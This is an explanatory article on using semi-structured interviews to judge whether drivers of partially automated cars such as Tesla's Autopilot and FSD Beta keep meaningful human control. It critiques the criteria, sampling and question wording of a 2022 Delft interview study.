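# Interviewing users of driver-assistance systems to judge whether they are in control of the car

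## What driver-assistance systems ask of the driver, and what human control means

Partial automation is driver-assistance technology that steers, accelerates and brakes a car while a human driver supervises it at all times. Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist are examples. Autopilot is for highways. Tesla extended the same functions to city streets with FSD Beta, test software it gave to selected drivers, and now sells the successor as FSD (Supervised). None of these products drives the car alone, despite their names.

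### What the driver still has to do

Engineers usually classify driving automation by which driving tasks the system does and which the driver does. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard behind the term "Level 2", divides moment-to-moment driving into steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. It then defines six levels of automation.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
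| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing continuous; at most it warns or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Looks out for objects and events, responds to them, supervises |
| 3 | Drives, under limited conditions | Takes over when the system requests it or the car evidently fails |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop | Rides as a passenger |
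| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a human could drive | Rides as a passenger |

Ordinary cruise control is Level 0 because it holds a set speed without responding to anything outside the car. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, is Level 1.

The main change for the driver comes between Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 3, a person is allowed to wait for an alert. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can hear without having monitored it. A Level 2 driver has to monitor the system, because it may make a mistake without warning.

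SAE International uses "supervise" for the driver's whole job, which is to decide whether the road and weather suit the system, monitor both the road and the system, correct the system's errors, and take over completely as soon as necessary. An intervention is any action that corrects, overrides or switches off the automation. A disengagement occurs when either the driver or the system switches the automation off.

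The standard allows glances away from the road, since drivers of ordinary cars also look away to tune a radio. Tesla asked more of new FSD Beta users, telling them in a message to keep their hands on the wheel and pay constant attention because the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

### Why supervising is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits, gives the classic account of the difficulty. A designer who considers the human operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including handling emergencies.

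Bainbridge gave several reasons why people do this residual job badly. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Manual skill fades without use, yet the operator takes over when something has already gone wrong and the task needs more skill than usual. Operators of manually run plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly has had no such time and acts on minimum information. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. She thought a plant should not exist if nobody could provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

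A driver in traffic has more to look at than an operator in a process plant, so the half-hour figure itself does not apply to cars. But the automation's mistakes are rare, and they become rarer as the system improves. Road emergencies also often unfold within seconds, and Bainbridge had the least hope that a human could step in successfully in such cases.

Complacency is the human-factors term for checking an automated system too little because it has been working well. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it occurs when people have to divide their attention between the automation and other tasks. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it, so it is hard to attribute to laziness or inexperience.

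Something similar happens on real roads. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted. Some multitasked more from the start, and others began to as they got used to the system.

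Carmakers try to counter this with attention checks, which use the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel or a cabin camera. According to IIHS, many Autopilot users quickly learned the timing of the reminders. Bainbridge had described the same weakness in an older remedy, making operators keep a log, where people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Responsible, able, and actually in control

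After a crash, people tend to confuse three questions: whether the driver is legally responsible, whether the driver was able to control the car, and whether the driver was actually controlling it.

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) points out that Tesla's safety documentation makes the driver responsible for overseeing the car, so a driver who fails to correct it in time may be liable for a collision. The extent of that liability depends on local law and the facts of the case. The SAE levels don't settle it, because SAE International describes them as technical rather than legal. Nor do they show whether a driver is actually supervising the car, since "Level 2" describes the driver's duties, which remain even when the driver neglects them.

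A driver may be able to control the car without doing so, or may do everything the system requires and still be unable to control it. A driver reading messages on an empty motorway could take over if he looked up, so he has the ability but is not using it. Another driver may be watching the road with both hands on the wheel when the car veers towards a barrier half a second away. She is doing everything that Tesla asks of her and cannot prevent the crash. A court might find either of them liable. People don't reliably base blame on whether the driver was able to control the car. Suryana and colleagues cite research in which people held drivers of partially automated cars disproportionately accountable for collisions, even where the system's limits left the drivers little chance to respond.

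### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is meant to be the kind of control people need over an automated system to be fairly held responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments feared a "responsibility gap". *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines this gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

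In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave a philosophical account of the concept and began to apply it to automated driving. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because a person may be able to press a button but lack the information to know when to press it, or may misunderstand what the system can do. Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control an action if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the first part of that theory into a necessary condition called tracking, and the second into one called tracing.

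Tracking requires that the system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software and hardware separates the person from the outcome. "Responsive" means that the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave correct answers while tracking the wrong property. Similarly, a car that stops at a red light only because the car ahead stopped has not tracked the light.

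*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) includes drivers' accounts of tracking both holding and failing. One Tesla driver described the car braking hard when the car in front did, faster than the driver could have. Tracking held because the car responded to an obvious reason to brake. Another driver recalled that when Tesla first released automatic lane changes, the car would cut people off or pull into a lane where someone was rapidly approaching. Everyone involved had a strong reason for the car to stay in its lane, so tracking failed when it moved.

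The relevant reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers rather than the driver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want cars to obey traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. A car that does not speed for a driver in a hurry may therefore still be tracking the relevant reasons. In their 2025 paper, Suryana and colleagues replace "reasons" with "expectations", by which they mean considerations that justify how a system ought to behave. This is close to the original meaning, but in an interview the word can easily be taken to include mere preferences.

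Whether the system follows the driver's reasons also depends on whether the driver counts as part of the system. One driver in the 2024 paper brakes by hand when the car does not slow down soon enough for a stop sign. The automation and the driver together followed that driver's reason, though the automation alone did not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include human operators in the system whose behaviour must follow reasons, whereas Suryana and colleagues ask whether the vehicle did what the driver wanted. If only the vehicle's behaviour is considered, every such intervention counts against tracking, even when the supervision worked as intended.

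Tracing requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role. The idea is older than automation. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving responsibly at the moment of a crash, but the responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink.

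Tracing holds through a driver who has learned that Autopilot sometimes brakes for no visible reason, keeps a foot near the accelerator to override it, and accepts that others could rightly blame her if she let the car cause a collision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate how tracing fails with an example about programmers and military commanders, which applies almost unchanged to cars. Suppose the engineers know exactly where the software fails but regard supervision as the driver's job. The driver knows that supervision is his job but wrongly believes that the software can handle roadworks. Tracing fails because no one both understands the software's limits and accepts responsibility for supervising it.

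The 2025 restatement by Suryana and colleagues is stricter than the 2018 wording because it requires a person who understands the system and accepts moral responsibility for its behaviour. For example, a driver might have read every warning and still insist that any crash would be the software's fault. He satisfies the 2018 wording because he is in a position to understand that others could rightly blame him, but his refusal to accept responsibility rules him out under the 2025 version.

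### Why anyone would ask the driver

Whether tracing holds depends partly on the driver's psychology. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this point about assisted cruise control, arguing that designers need data on when drivers are in practice able and motivated to do their part. One way to get such data is a semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer asks a fixed list of mostly open questions and can add follow-up questions. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) draws on 103 such interviews, which Delft University of Technology held with Tesla drivers in 2022. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether drivers disengage Autopilot and FSD Beta, and why or why not. The reasons matter most, because a yes alone would add little to what the car's own data could show.

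To compare many such answers, researchers attach codes to passages of the transcripts. A code is a label for what the passage is evidence of. One driver told Nordhoff, "I didn't use it on that trip because I was tired", and she coded the remark as "fatigue and intoxication". Researchers who use the same codes on every transcript can see how often a reason comes up and read all its instances side by side.

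Cars also log technical data, and Nordhoff notes that most research on disengagements has relied on such data. A log can show that the driver braked and the automation switched off at a particular second, but not what the driver understood, expected or intended. Drivers told Nordhoff that they had switched the system off because they expected it to fail, a passenger was uncomfortable, its behaviour embarrassed them in front of other road users, or they enjoy driving. Some could give no reason. These cases can all look the same in the pedal data, but they are very different evidence about the driver's supervision of the system.

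Logs are even less informative when the driver takes no action. Suppose a driver watches a junction closely, judges that the car is already slowing for a cyclist, and leaves the pedals alone. Her steering and pedal record will look just like an inattentive driver's. A cabin camera helps by recording where she looked, but it cannot show what she expected the car to do next, or what she was ready to do if it didn't. To learn that, a researcher needs self-report, meaning what people say about their own behaviour, attention or reasons, and people can be wrong about all of these.

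## Deciding what the interviews must show

Before searching a transcript for "tracking", a coder needs to know whose reasons count, which of those reasons count, which behaviour of the car to compare them with, and what a driver has to say for a passage to count as evidence for or against tracking. Suryana and colleagues decided all this in the first two steps of their 2025 analysis, before they looked for passages in the existing 2022 Tesla interviews. The interviewers had not designed their questions around meaningful human control or introduced drivers to the idea, so some of the criteria fit the available answers better than they fit the philosophical theory.

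### Whose expectations count

In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) classify the people whose reasons can shape a car's behaviour by whether they are internal or external to the system, and by how closely in time and space their intentions influence the moving car. The driver is internal and near, while society at large is external and distant.

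Reasons lie on a similar scale. Wanting to steer round a pothole is an operational reason, wanting to change lanes to reach an off-ramp is tactical, and wanting to get home is strategic. Regulations and the social norms behind them are even more distant. Distant reasons influence the car's behaviour through its design. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, gives the example of an update that makes a vehicle extra cautious, with a low maximum speed and a larger gap to other vehicles.

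Suryana and colleagues chose two agents from this scheme, the driver (near internal) and the manufacturer (distant internal). They considered only each agent's tactical expectations about safety. Drivers expect the car to prevent accidents, for instance by warning them or braking in an emergency, and the manufacturer expects the car to comply with safety standards.

This leaves out many people, as the paper acknowledges. One driver worried about the car braking in fast traffic because "people are anticipating you to stay at your speed". The remark is about what the drivers behind expect, but the analysis includes it only as this driver's own unease.

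Considering only the expectation of safety also removes conflicts between reasons. Calvert and Mecacci simulated a highly automated car overtaking a cyclist, and defined tracking as the sum of two scores, one for safety and one for a short journey. Waiting behind the cyclist improves the safety score but worsens the journey score. If safety were the only criterion, a car that never overtook anyone could do very well.

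### Which parts of the car to ask about

The next choice was which features stand for the car's behaviour. Suryana and colleagues picked four because they considered them critical for safety and thought they directly influenced what the vehicle does:

- automatic emergency braking, which brakes for vehicles or obstacles in the car's path
- forward and side collision warning
- blind spot monitoring, which warns of vehicles the driver may not see during a lane change
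- lane departure avoidance, which applies corrective steering to help keep the car in its lane.

This is an odd list for a study of partial automation. Two of the four only warn the driver, so they affect the car's movement only if the driver reacts. The SAE scale classes warnings and emergency braking as Level 0. Lane departure avoidance comes closest to what Autopilot does, but the code covers more than its definition, because the remarks under it are mostly about Autopilot's ordinary, continuous steering. One driver praised that steering after a 7,500-mile trip from Connecticut to California and back.

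The 2024 analysis of the same interviews, also by Suryana and colleagues, instead used the driving tasks of accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping to a lane. These tasks are better for judging human control of Autopilot because they are the work the driver has handed over. The four safety features are more useful for studying the car's backup protection.

### Two tests of tracking

The 2025 paper tests tracking with two criteria. The first, "ad-SOTIF", is an adjusted version of "safety of the intended functionality", a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. A coder compares what the driver describes with Tesla's website description of the feature, and marks a match with a plus or a deviation with a minus. For the second, "PST" (perceived safety and trust), the coder marks a plus if the driver sounds confident in the system or safe using it, and a minus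 if the driver sounds distrustful or at risk.

Suryana and colleagues wanted both because a technically safe system can still fail people's expectations if they find it unpredictable. They included trust because it is closely related to perceived safety, and because drivers may reveal how safe they feel without using the word "safe".

Each passage then falls into one of four combinations.

| Matches specification (ad-SOTIF) | Driver feels safe or trusts it (PST) | Example | Verdict on tracking |
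| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + | + | The car brakes for a vehicle that stopped suddenly, which the driver had not seen. The driver is grateful. | Tracked |
| + | − | The car stays in its lane but passes very close to parked vehicles. The driver feels unsafe. | Partially tracked |
| − | − | The car brakes because it wrongly judges that an oncoming car is entering its lane. The driver is annoyed. | Not tracked |
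| − | + | Invented example: the car brakes for nothing, and the driver feels safe anyway because a foot is ready on the accelerator. | None given |

The last example is invented because the 2025 analysis found no passage of that kind. Drivers might always notice and dislike a malfunction, or the gap might result from the method, since both codes come from the same driver's words. A coder learns about a braking error only if the driver mentions it, and drivers tend to mention errors that bothered them. A driver who mistook the error for sensible caution would describe a feature that works. The criterion for the manufacturer's expectations therefore partly measures how the driver felt.

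There is some evidence that the missing combination exists. Suryana and colleagues (2024) counted 54 instances in which drivers felt safe, and in 13 of them the car had not done what the driver wanted. One driver kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking and said, "That's how I feel very safe." Some of the 13 are doubtful, though. In one, the driver was praising the car for leaving its indicator on throughout a lane change. The 2024 test also differs from ad-SOTIF, because a car can fail to do what its driver wants while doing exactly what the manufacturer specified.

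The driver with a foot on the accelerator shows another weakness of PST. That driver feels safe because they can override the car, but PST would record a plus for the feature when the driver was expressing confidence in their own supervision. In a study of human control, a coder should separate confidence in the feature from confidence in one's own supervision, because the latter is a much better sign of human control.

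It can also be unclear whether a car's behavior matches its specification. One driver's car stayed in a lane that became a turning lane and then drove straight through it. Suryana and colleagues write that lane departure avoidance was "still functioning as intended", since it kept the car in a lane, but they code the passage as a deviation from specification. The car that came too close to parked vehicles also kept its lane, but they code that passage as a match. They also count a camera blinded by sunlight as a deviation, although Tesla's manual warns that some weather conditions can interfere with the system. Before anyone starts coding, a codebook needs a rule about whether documented limitations are part of the specification, because a failure that the manual predicts is a match if they are and a deviation if they aren't.

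Even a perfect comparison with the specification would not establish safety. ad-SOTIF is named after a standard that deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the function, as designed, isn't good enough for the situation. ad-SOTIF itself checks conformity with a product description, and a car can do everything on the manufacturer's website and still have these hazards.

### Three tests of tracing

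For tracing, Suryana and colleagues combined Tesla's instructions to FSD Beta users with Calvert and Mecacci's division of tracing into knowledge, capacity and moral awareness. The result has three criteria:

- Knowledge: the driver knows to stay alert and to keep both hands on the wheel.
- Capability: the driver can take corrective action.
- Moral awareness: the driver maintains responsibility for operating the car.

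The evidence for knowledge came from the questions "Do you typically keep your hands on the steering wheel at all times?" and "Are you typically fully attentive and alert at all times?" Both are about compliance, but people break rules they know, and some follow rules without understanding them. One driver knew the rule well enough to get round it, resting both hands under the wheel on quiet highways and jiggling it whenever a reminder appeared. Another kept hands on the wheel "mostly so I don't get dinged", which shows knowledge of the penalty but perhaps not of why Tesla wants hands there.

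The paper partly recognises the problem. It describes drivers who reported using both hands as having "either understood or actively practised this behaviour", and it concludes that drivers can know they must stay alert while their behaviour varies. The label "knowledge" is therefore wrong for what the coder is counting. The interviewers also asked about knowledge directly, by asking drivers whether certain statements were correct, including that Autopilot makes driving autonomous and that it is a hands-on feature. Those answers would have been better evidence for this criterion, but the tracing analysis did not use them.

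A bigger omission is knowledge of the system's limits. Calvert and Mecacci treat knowledge as the product of training and experience, and they require someone to understand what the system can do. A driver can recite instructions such as "stay alert" and "hands on the wheel" without knowing that the car may misread roadworks.

The question about capability, "Do you typically stay prepared to take corrective actions at all times?", has a similar problem. Drivers who answer yes are saying they are ready to act, but they may still react too slowly, or have too little time for anyone to react. Suryana and colleagues cite a simulator study by Paula and colleagues in which 78% of drivers were unable to override phantom braking, which is braking with no real obstacle.

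Calvert and Mecacci measured capacity from past performance in their cyclist simulation. It started from a base level and fell with the share of overtaking manoeuvres that went badly because the cyclist moved into the car's path. If *b* is that share, the values they chose give

capacity = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2*b*) = 1 − *b*

so a car with one bad manoeuvre in ten has a capacity of 0.9. They call their parameter values arbitrary, and the simulated car drives itself, so the number means nothing for a Tesla driver. The principle does carry over, because it makes capability a matter of what happened when somebody had to act.

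They also multiplied knowledge by capacity, reasoning that each is irrelevant without the other, which seems right. The 2025 interview analysis has no equivalent rule, so it leaves open what a coder should conclude about a driver who has full knowledge but reacts too late. Their decision to add tracking to tracing to get a total for meaningful human control, which they also call arbitrary, is harder to defend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make both conditions necessary, but in a sum the car's good behavior could compensate for the lack of any responsible human.

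Coders judged moral awareness from answers to a question about maintaining control and responsibility. The published question list omits the exact wording, which Suryana and colleagues inferred from drivers who read it aloud, such as one who answered, "Do not maintain control and responsibility for my car? I strongly disagree." The question combines control and responsibility, but a driver might accept responsibility for a car they were not controlling. Legal and moral responsibility are also mixed up. One driver said that blaming Autopilot would lose the case in court, but this is a prediction about how judges would rule, and someone who thought the law unfair could make the same prediction.

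The timing of the question also matters. Suryana (2026) claims, in the propositions accompanying a Delft doctoral thesis, that human operators keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is even roughly right, a driver's answer in a video call is weak evidence of how responsible that driver feels on an empty motorway.

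### Why the driver is the accountable person

All three tracing criteria apply to the driver. Suryana and colleagues' reason is that Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers. Before using Autopilot, drivers must agree to keep their hands on the wheel and "remain in control of and responsible for" the car.

If the manufacturer has passed moral responsibility on, the driver is the obvious person to bear it, so there is some merit in checking whether the driver can control the car.

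But whether Tesla can pass responsibility on to the driver is part of the dispute. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, by Calvert, Johnsen and George, discusses four kinds of responsibility gap, including the culpability gap, the risk that nobody can legitimately be blamed. A driver's click on "agree" does not make it legitimate to blame them if they never had a fair chance to prevent the harm. The 2025 paper cites researchers who similarly argue that it is ethically questionable to fault drivers for failures that come from the design of Level 2 and Level 3 systems.

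Interviewing only drivers also limits what a negative result can show. Calvert and Mecacci say that the person whom tracing requires need not be the driver. Tracing holds if drivers meet the criteria, but if they don't, an engineer or a manager who wasn't interviewed still might. A study of drivers can therefore show that tracing through the driver has failed, but not that tracing has failed altogether. The narrower finding is still serious for a product whose safety case depends on the driver.

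### A different set of criteria

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) starts from the same two conditions and turns them into four properties of the whole system of humans and software. One of its test cases is a car much like a Tesla, whose maker advertises its autonomous features but requires the driver to supervise constantly.

Their first property is an explicit domain of use that covers where the system ought to operate as well as where it can. For example, a car may be able to steer itself past a school at closing time, but someone should have decided whether that is acceptable. Interviews can show whether drivers know these limits, but the limits themselves are in design documents.

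The second property is that humans and software have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, meaning roughly that their pictures of the situation and of each other fit together. Interviews are good for studying the driver's representation. One Tesla driver described constantly comparing the cars on the display with the cars outside, looking for anything the system had missed. The 2025 analysis lists this remark under blind spot monitoring, as an example of a feature that works and inspires trust. For the second property, it would be more interesting as evidence that the driver was supervising the system.

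The third property requires a person's responsibility to be commensurate with their ability and authority to control the system. An attentive driver whose car veers towards a barrier half a second away can meet all three tracing criteria, but the case fails on the third property because the driver's responsibility exceeds their ability to control the car.

The fourth property is an explicit link between the software's actions and the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility. Those humans need not be drivers, so a researcher would have to look at the manufacturer as well.

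The four properties are a better standard than the 2025 criteria, mainly because of the third property. But they are much harder to apply to a transcript, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wrote them for people designing systems. An interview study can reasonably keep the criteria of Suryana and colleagues and add knowledge of the system's limits and a match between responsibility and ability. The table includes both additions, and its second column relies on drivers answering candidly.

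| Criterion | What an interview can settle | What it can only suggest | What needs other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour matches specification (ad-SOTIF) | What the driver noticed and how they interpreted it | Whether the feature departed from its specification | What the car did, and what the manufacturer specified for that software version |
| Perceived safety and trust (PST) | Whether the driver feels safe, and whether that rests on the car or on being able to override it | Whether the feeling changes how closely the driver watches | Whether the car deserves the trust |
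| Knowledge of the rules | Whether the driver can state them, if asked directly | Whether the driver follows them | How often the driver's hands are on the wheel and eyes on the road |
| Knowledge of the system's limits | What the driver believes the car cannot handle | Whether the driver would recognise such a situation in traffic | Whether those beliefs are true |
| Capability | What the driver intends to do if the car makes a mistake | Whether the driver usually stays ready | Whether the driver can act correctly in the time available |
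| Moral awareness | Whether the driver accepts responsibility when asked | Whether that acceptance lasts through a long, quiet drive | Whether anyone at the manufacturer also accepts responsibility |
| Responsibility matches ability | Whether the driver thinks the arrangement is fair | Whether there were occasions when the driver could not have stepped in | How much time and control the car leaves the driver |

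## Choosing the drivers and asking the questions

How much researchers can establish from an interview depends on which drivers agree to talk and how the interviewer asks the questions. The 2022 Tesla interviews are a useful example of both, because the Delft researchers published nearly all their questions and acknowledged how unusual their drivers were.

### The 2022 Tesla interviews

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe the method most fully in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. They looked for drivers in online communities for Tesla owners on Discord, Facebook, Reddit, YouTube, the Tesla Motors Club forum and elsewhere. Suryana and colleagues add that participants then referred others by email. The recruiters focused on the United States and Canada, the only places where FSD Beta was available, and relied on drivers' own reports that they had access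 to the software.

Tesla had already selected which drivers could use FSD Beta. It first gave the software to people such as presidents of owners' clubs, YouTubers and influencers, and later to drivers with a high "safety score", its rating of how carefully a customer drives.

The researchers held 103 interviews over Zoom between February and June 2022, recording audio and video. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. Each driver got a link to the questions and read through them on screen at their own pace. Nordhoff and colleagues wanted to influence the answers as little as possible, so the interviewer mostly listened, asked follow-up questions when an answer was unclear or raised something new, and encouraged drivers to skip questions they had already covered.

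| Characteristic | The 103 drivers |
| --- | --- |
| Age | Mean 43, standard deviation 14 |
| Gender | 91% men, 9% women |
| Education | 52% bachelor's or master's degree, 27% college degree, 13% high school diploma, 8% PhD |
| Most common occupations | 30% engineers, 8% managers, 7% retired |
| Most common homes | California 20%, Colorado 8%, Florida 7% |
| Access | 82% Autopilot and FSD Beta, 18% Autopilot only |
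| Average experience | 26.8 months with Autopilot, 8.1 months with FSD Beta |

The published papers disagree on two details. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) gives the mean age of the same drivers as 42, which makes no practical difference. The number of German interviews matters a little more. Nordhoff and colleagues list five, with respondents 4, 9, 15, 47 and 89. Suryana and colleagues report dropping four German interviews because they feared mistranslation, which left 99 interviews in total. They also quote respondent 47, in English, on keeping hands on the wheel, so they probably kept that interview.

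The main part of the interview had 35 questions, most of them open:

- Questions 1–3 asked whether the driver had FSD Beta and how they had learned to use the systems.
- Questions 4–7 covered experiences, benefits and risks, expectations, reasons for use, and whether the driver had ever stopped for a prolonged period.
- Questions 8–11 gave four statements for the driver to judge, such as "There are no safety issues with Autopilot".
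- Questions 12–18 were about feeling safe or unsafe.
- Questions 19–23 were about trust, and ended by asking drivers to compare themselves with other drivers and with the two systems.
- Questions 24–35 were about use: hands, attention, other activities, disengagements, eyes, feet, readiness to act, and changes over time.

A second part, mostly closed questions, collected personal details, travel habits and attitudes to traffic safety.

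Thirty-five questions in 78 minutes leaves just over two minutes for each, even without the second part. Drivers also had to answer separately for Autopilot and FSD Beta. Few people could reconstruct a takeover properly at that pace. The list suits a broad survey of drivers' views on Autopilot, which is roughly what its designers wanted. A study of human control could drop half the questions and use the time to ask what drivers did on particular drives.

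### Who is missing, and what that does to the conclusions

Nordhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their drivers were more interested, enthusiastic, outspoken and positive than the general population, and perhaps more willing to take risks to test the system's limits. These biases don't all skew the results in the same direction.

Misunderstandings in this sample generalise better to other drivers than correct understanding does. An engineer who reads owners' forums probably knows more about phantom braking than someone who got Autopilot with a company car. If the engineer misunderstands the system, other drivers probably do too, but we can infer little about them if the engineer understands it.

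That argument doesn't work for dangerous behaviour. Someone who treats the car as a hobby may try things that an ordinary owner wouldn't think of, such as testing how long it will drive with a weight on the steering wheel. The share of these 103 drivers who tried such things could easily be higher than the share among all owners.

Tesla's own selection of drivers mostly affects the answers about FSD Beta. Drivers had to earn access, and Tesla told them the car would send back driving data to confirm they were still eligible. This gave them a reason to supervise carefully that a customer who buys the successor may not have.

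For a study of human control, the most serious gap in the sample is people who no longer use these systems. A driver whose supervision failed badly enough may be dead, injured, in a legal dispute or driving something else. Someone who switched Autopilot off for good after a fright has little reason to stay in an FSD Beta forum. Question 7 is about long breaks, but the people who answer it are mostly those who came back. Without the drivers who left, it is hard to interpret a driver's claim to have always taken over in time. If one driver in a hundred failed to take over in time and then left, the other ninety-nine can all truthfully say that they always have.

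Most of the drivers had both systems, and the interviewer wanted to know how the two differed. FSD Beta made frequent mistakes in 2022, so Autopilot may have seemed more restful than it would have on its own. To check for this contrast effect, one could separately count the answers of the 18% who had only Autopilot, about 19 people, and see whether they describe the same relaxation.

Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla’s Autopilot?*, recruited in almost the opposite way, inviting people from a University of Iowa research registry who had adaptive cruise control in their own cars but had never used Autopilot. Ten commuters had two training sessions and drove a Tesla Model S to work for a week, and nine of them gave an interview afterward. This design avoids Tesla fans and Tesla's preselection, and largely avoids the survivor problem.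 But drivers have little time to become complacent in a week, and Salehi and colleagues think that taking part may have made them pay closer attention to the systems than other drivers would. The design is better for studying what new drivers understand than for studying how experienced drivers monitor the road.

A new study should recruit most of its drivers outside the forums, through dealers, vehicle registration records or research registries. It should also set minimum numbers for groups the Delft sample barely reached, including new owners, women and people who drive a partner's Tesla. Former users should get a separate, short interview that begins with the last time they switched the system on.

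### How many drivers are enough

Suppose that a share *p* of drivers would mention some behaviour in an interview, and that each interview is an independent random draw from those drivers. The probability that at least one of *n* drivers mentions it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The middle column below gives the result for a behaviour that 5% of drivers would mention. The last column gives the probability that at least five drivers mention it.

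| Interviews | At least one mention | At least five mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.3% |
| 60 | 95% | 18% |
| 103 | 99.5% | 59% |

The last column matters because Nordhoff and colleagues created a sub-category only when at least five respondents had mentioned it. A behaviour that 5% of drivers would mention was almost certain to come up somewhere in the 103 interviews, but there was a 41% chance that fewer than five respondents would mention it. The rule keeps the list of findings manageable, but it suits a safety study poorly, because one credible account of a driver who could not take over may be the most important finding. Nordhoff and colleagues warn that the less frequent sub-categories are not necessarily minor. A simple remedy is to keep the threshold for common themes and list the rare, dangerous ones separately.

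The share of drivers who would mention a behaviour, *p*, is also smaller than the share who do it. If 10% of drivers sometimes read their email on the motorway and half of them would admit it, *p* is 5%. Friends tend to have similar habits and hear the same advice, so interviewing 103 people, some of them recruited through referrals, gives less information than interviewing 103 strangers. Extra interviews can't make up for missing the drivers who would never agree to take part.

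Even if no driver in the sample mentions a behaviour, other drivers might. If none of 103 drivers mentions it, the 95% upper limit on the share who would mention it is still about 3%.

Qualitative researchers usually stop interviewing when they reach saturation. *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), by the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, introduced this idea as the point at which more data no longer help to develop a category of the theory. Researchers now use the word more loosely for the point at which new interviews add little or nothing, as *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* explains.

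Interviews can reach saturation, the point where they stop producing new themes, early. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes an analysis of 60 interviews that reached it by the twelfth, and another analysis that reached it at the seventeenth. Research across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40 interviews. The same review describes a stopping rule by Francis and colleagues, in which researchers choose an initial sample of, say, ten interviews, then stop once a further run of, say, three has produced nothing new.

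The rule works well for common themes, such as why people like Autopilot on long trips, but badly for rare ones. A behaviour that 5% of drivers would mention has a 51% chance of not appearing in the first thirteen interviews, so a researcher could reach saturation and still miss it. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) reports that there is no agreed minimum number of interviews. It also notes that most research on saturation used in-person interviews, whereas the Delft researchers used video calls.

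Malterud and colleagues proposed information power as an alternative way to decide sample size. As *Determinants of readiness to implement forensic patient-oriented research* summarises it, a study needs fewer people when its aim is narrow, its participants are highly specific to the topic, existing theory guides it, the data are rich and the analysis focuses on a single case. The paper used this idea to justify a sample of 35 in its study of a high-secure hospital.

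The Delft interviews had specific participants and rich data, but their aims were broad, and Suryana and colleagues applied the theory of meaningful human control only afterwards. If a study were built around that theory and devoted most of each interview to takeovers, 35 drivers would probably be enough to learn how supervision fails. The interviewers would still have only an 83% chance of hearing about a behaviour that 5% of drivers show. They also could not estimate how common any failure is among drivers in general, which would require a survey of a random sample.

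### Questions that invite a yes

Question 26 in the Delft list was "Are you typically fully attentive and alert at all times?" "Typically" allows exceptions but "at all times" rules them out, so a driver who daydreams once a week could honestly answer either way. "Attentive" and "alert" also differ, since a driver can be wide awake but absorbed in a podcast. Drivers also need to have noticed their own lapses to answer accurately, and people lost in thought often don't notice.

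The bigger problem is that the good answer is obvious. Questions 25, 26, 31, 32 and 34 ask whether drivers keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, keep their eyes on the road, monitor the surroundings and stay prepared to act. Every question includes the words "typically" and "at all times", and on screen they look like a checklist of Tesla's rules. Plenty of drivers admitted to breaking the rules, which suggests that they felt comfortable with the interviewer, but nobody knows how many others claimed to follow the rules when they didn't.

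The order of the questions probably made this worse. Question 10 asks whether it is correct that "Autopilot is a hands-on feature", which reminds drivers of the rule before question 25 asks about their hands. Question 23 asks drivers to rate themselves on a scale from "much worse" to "much better", immediately before the questions about how they use the car. People who have just called themselves better drivers have a reason to give answers that fit that rating. Questions 10 and 23 could go at the end.

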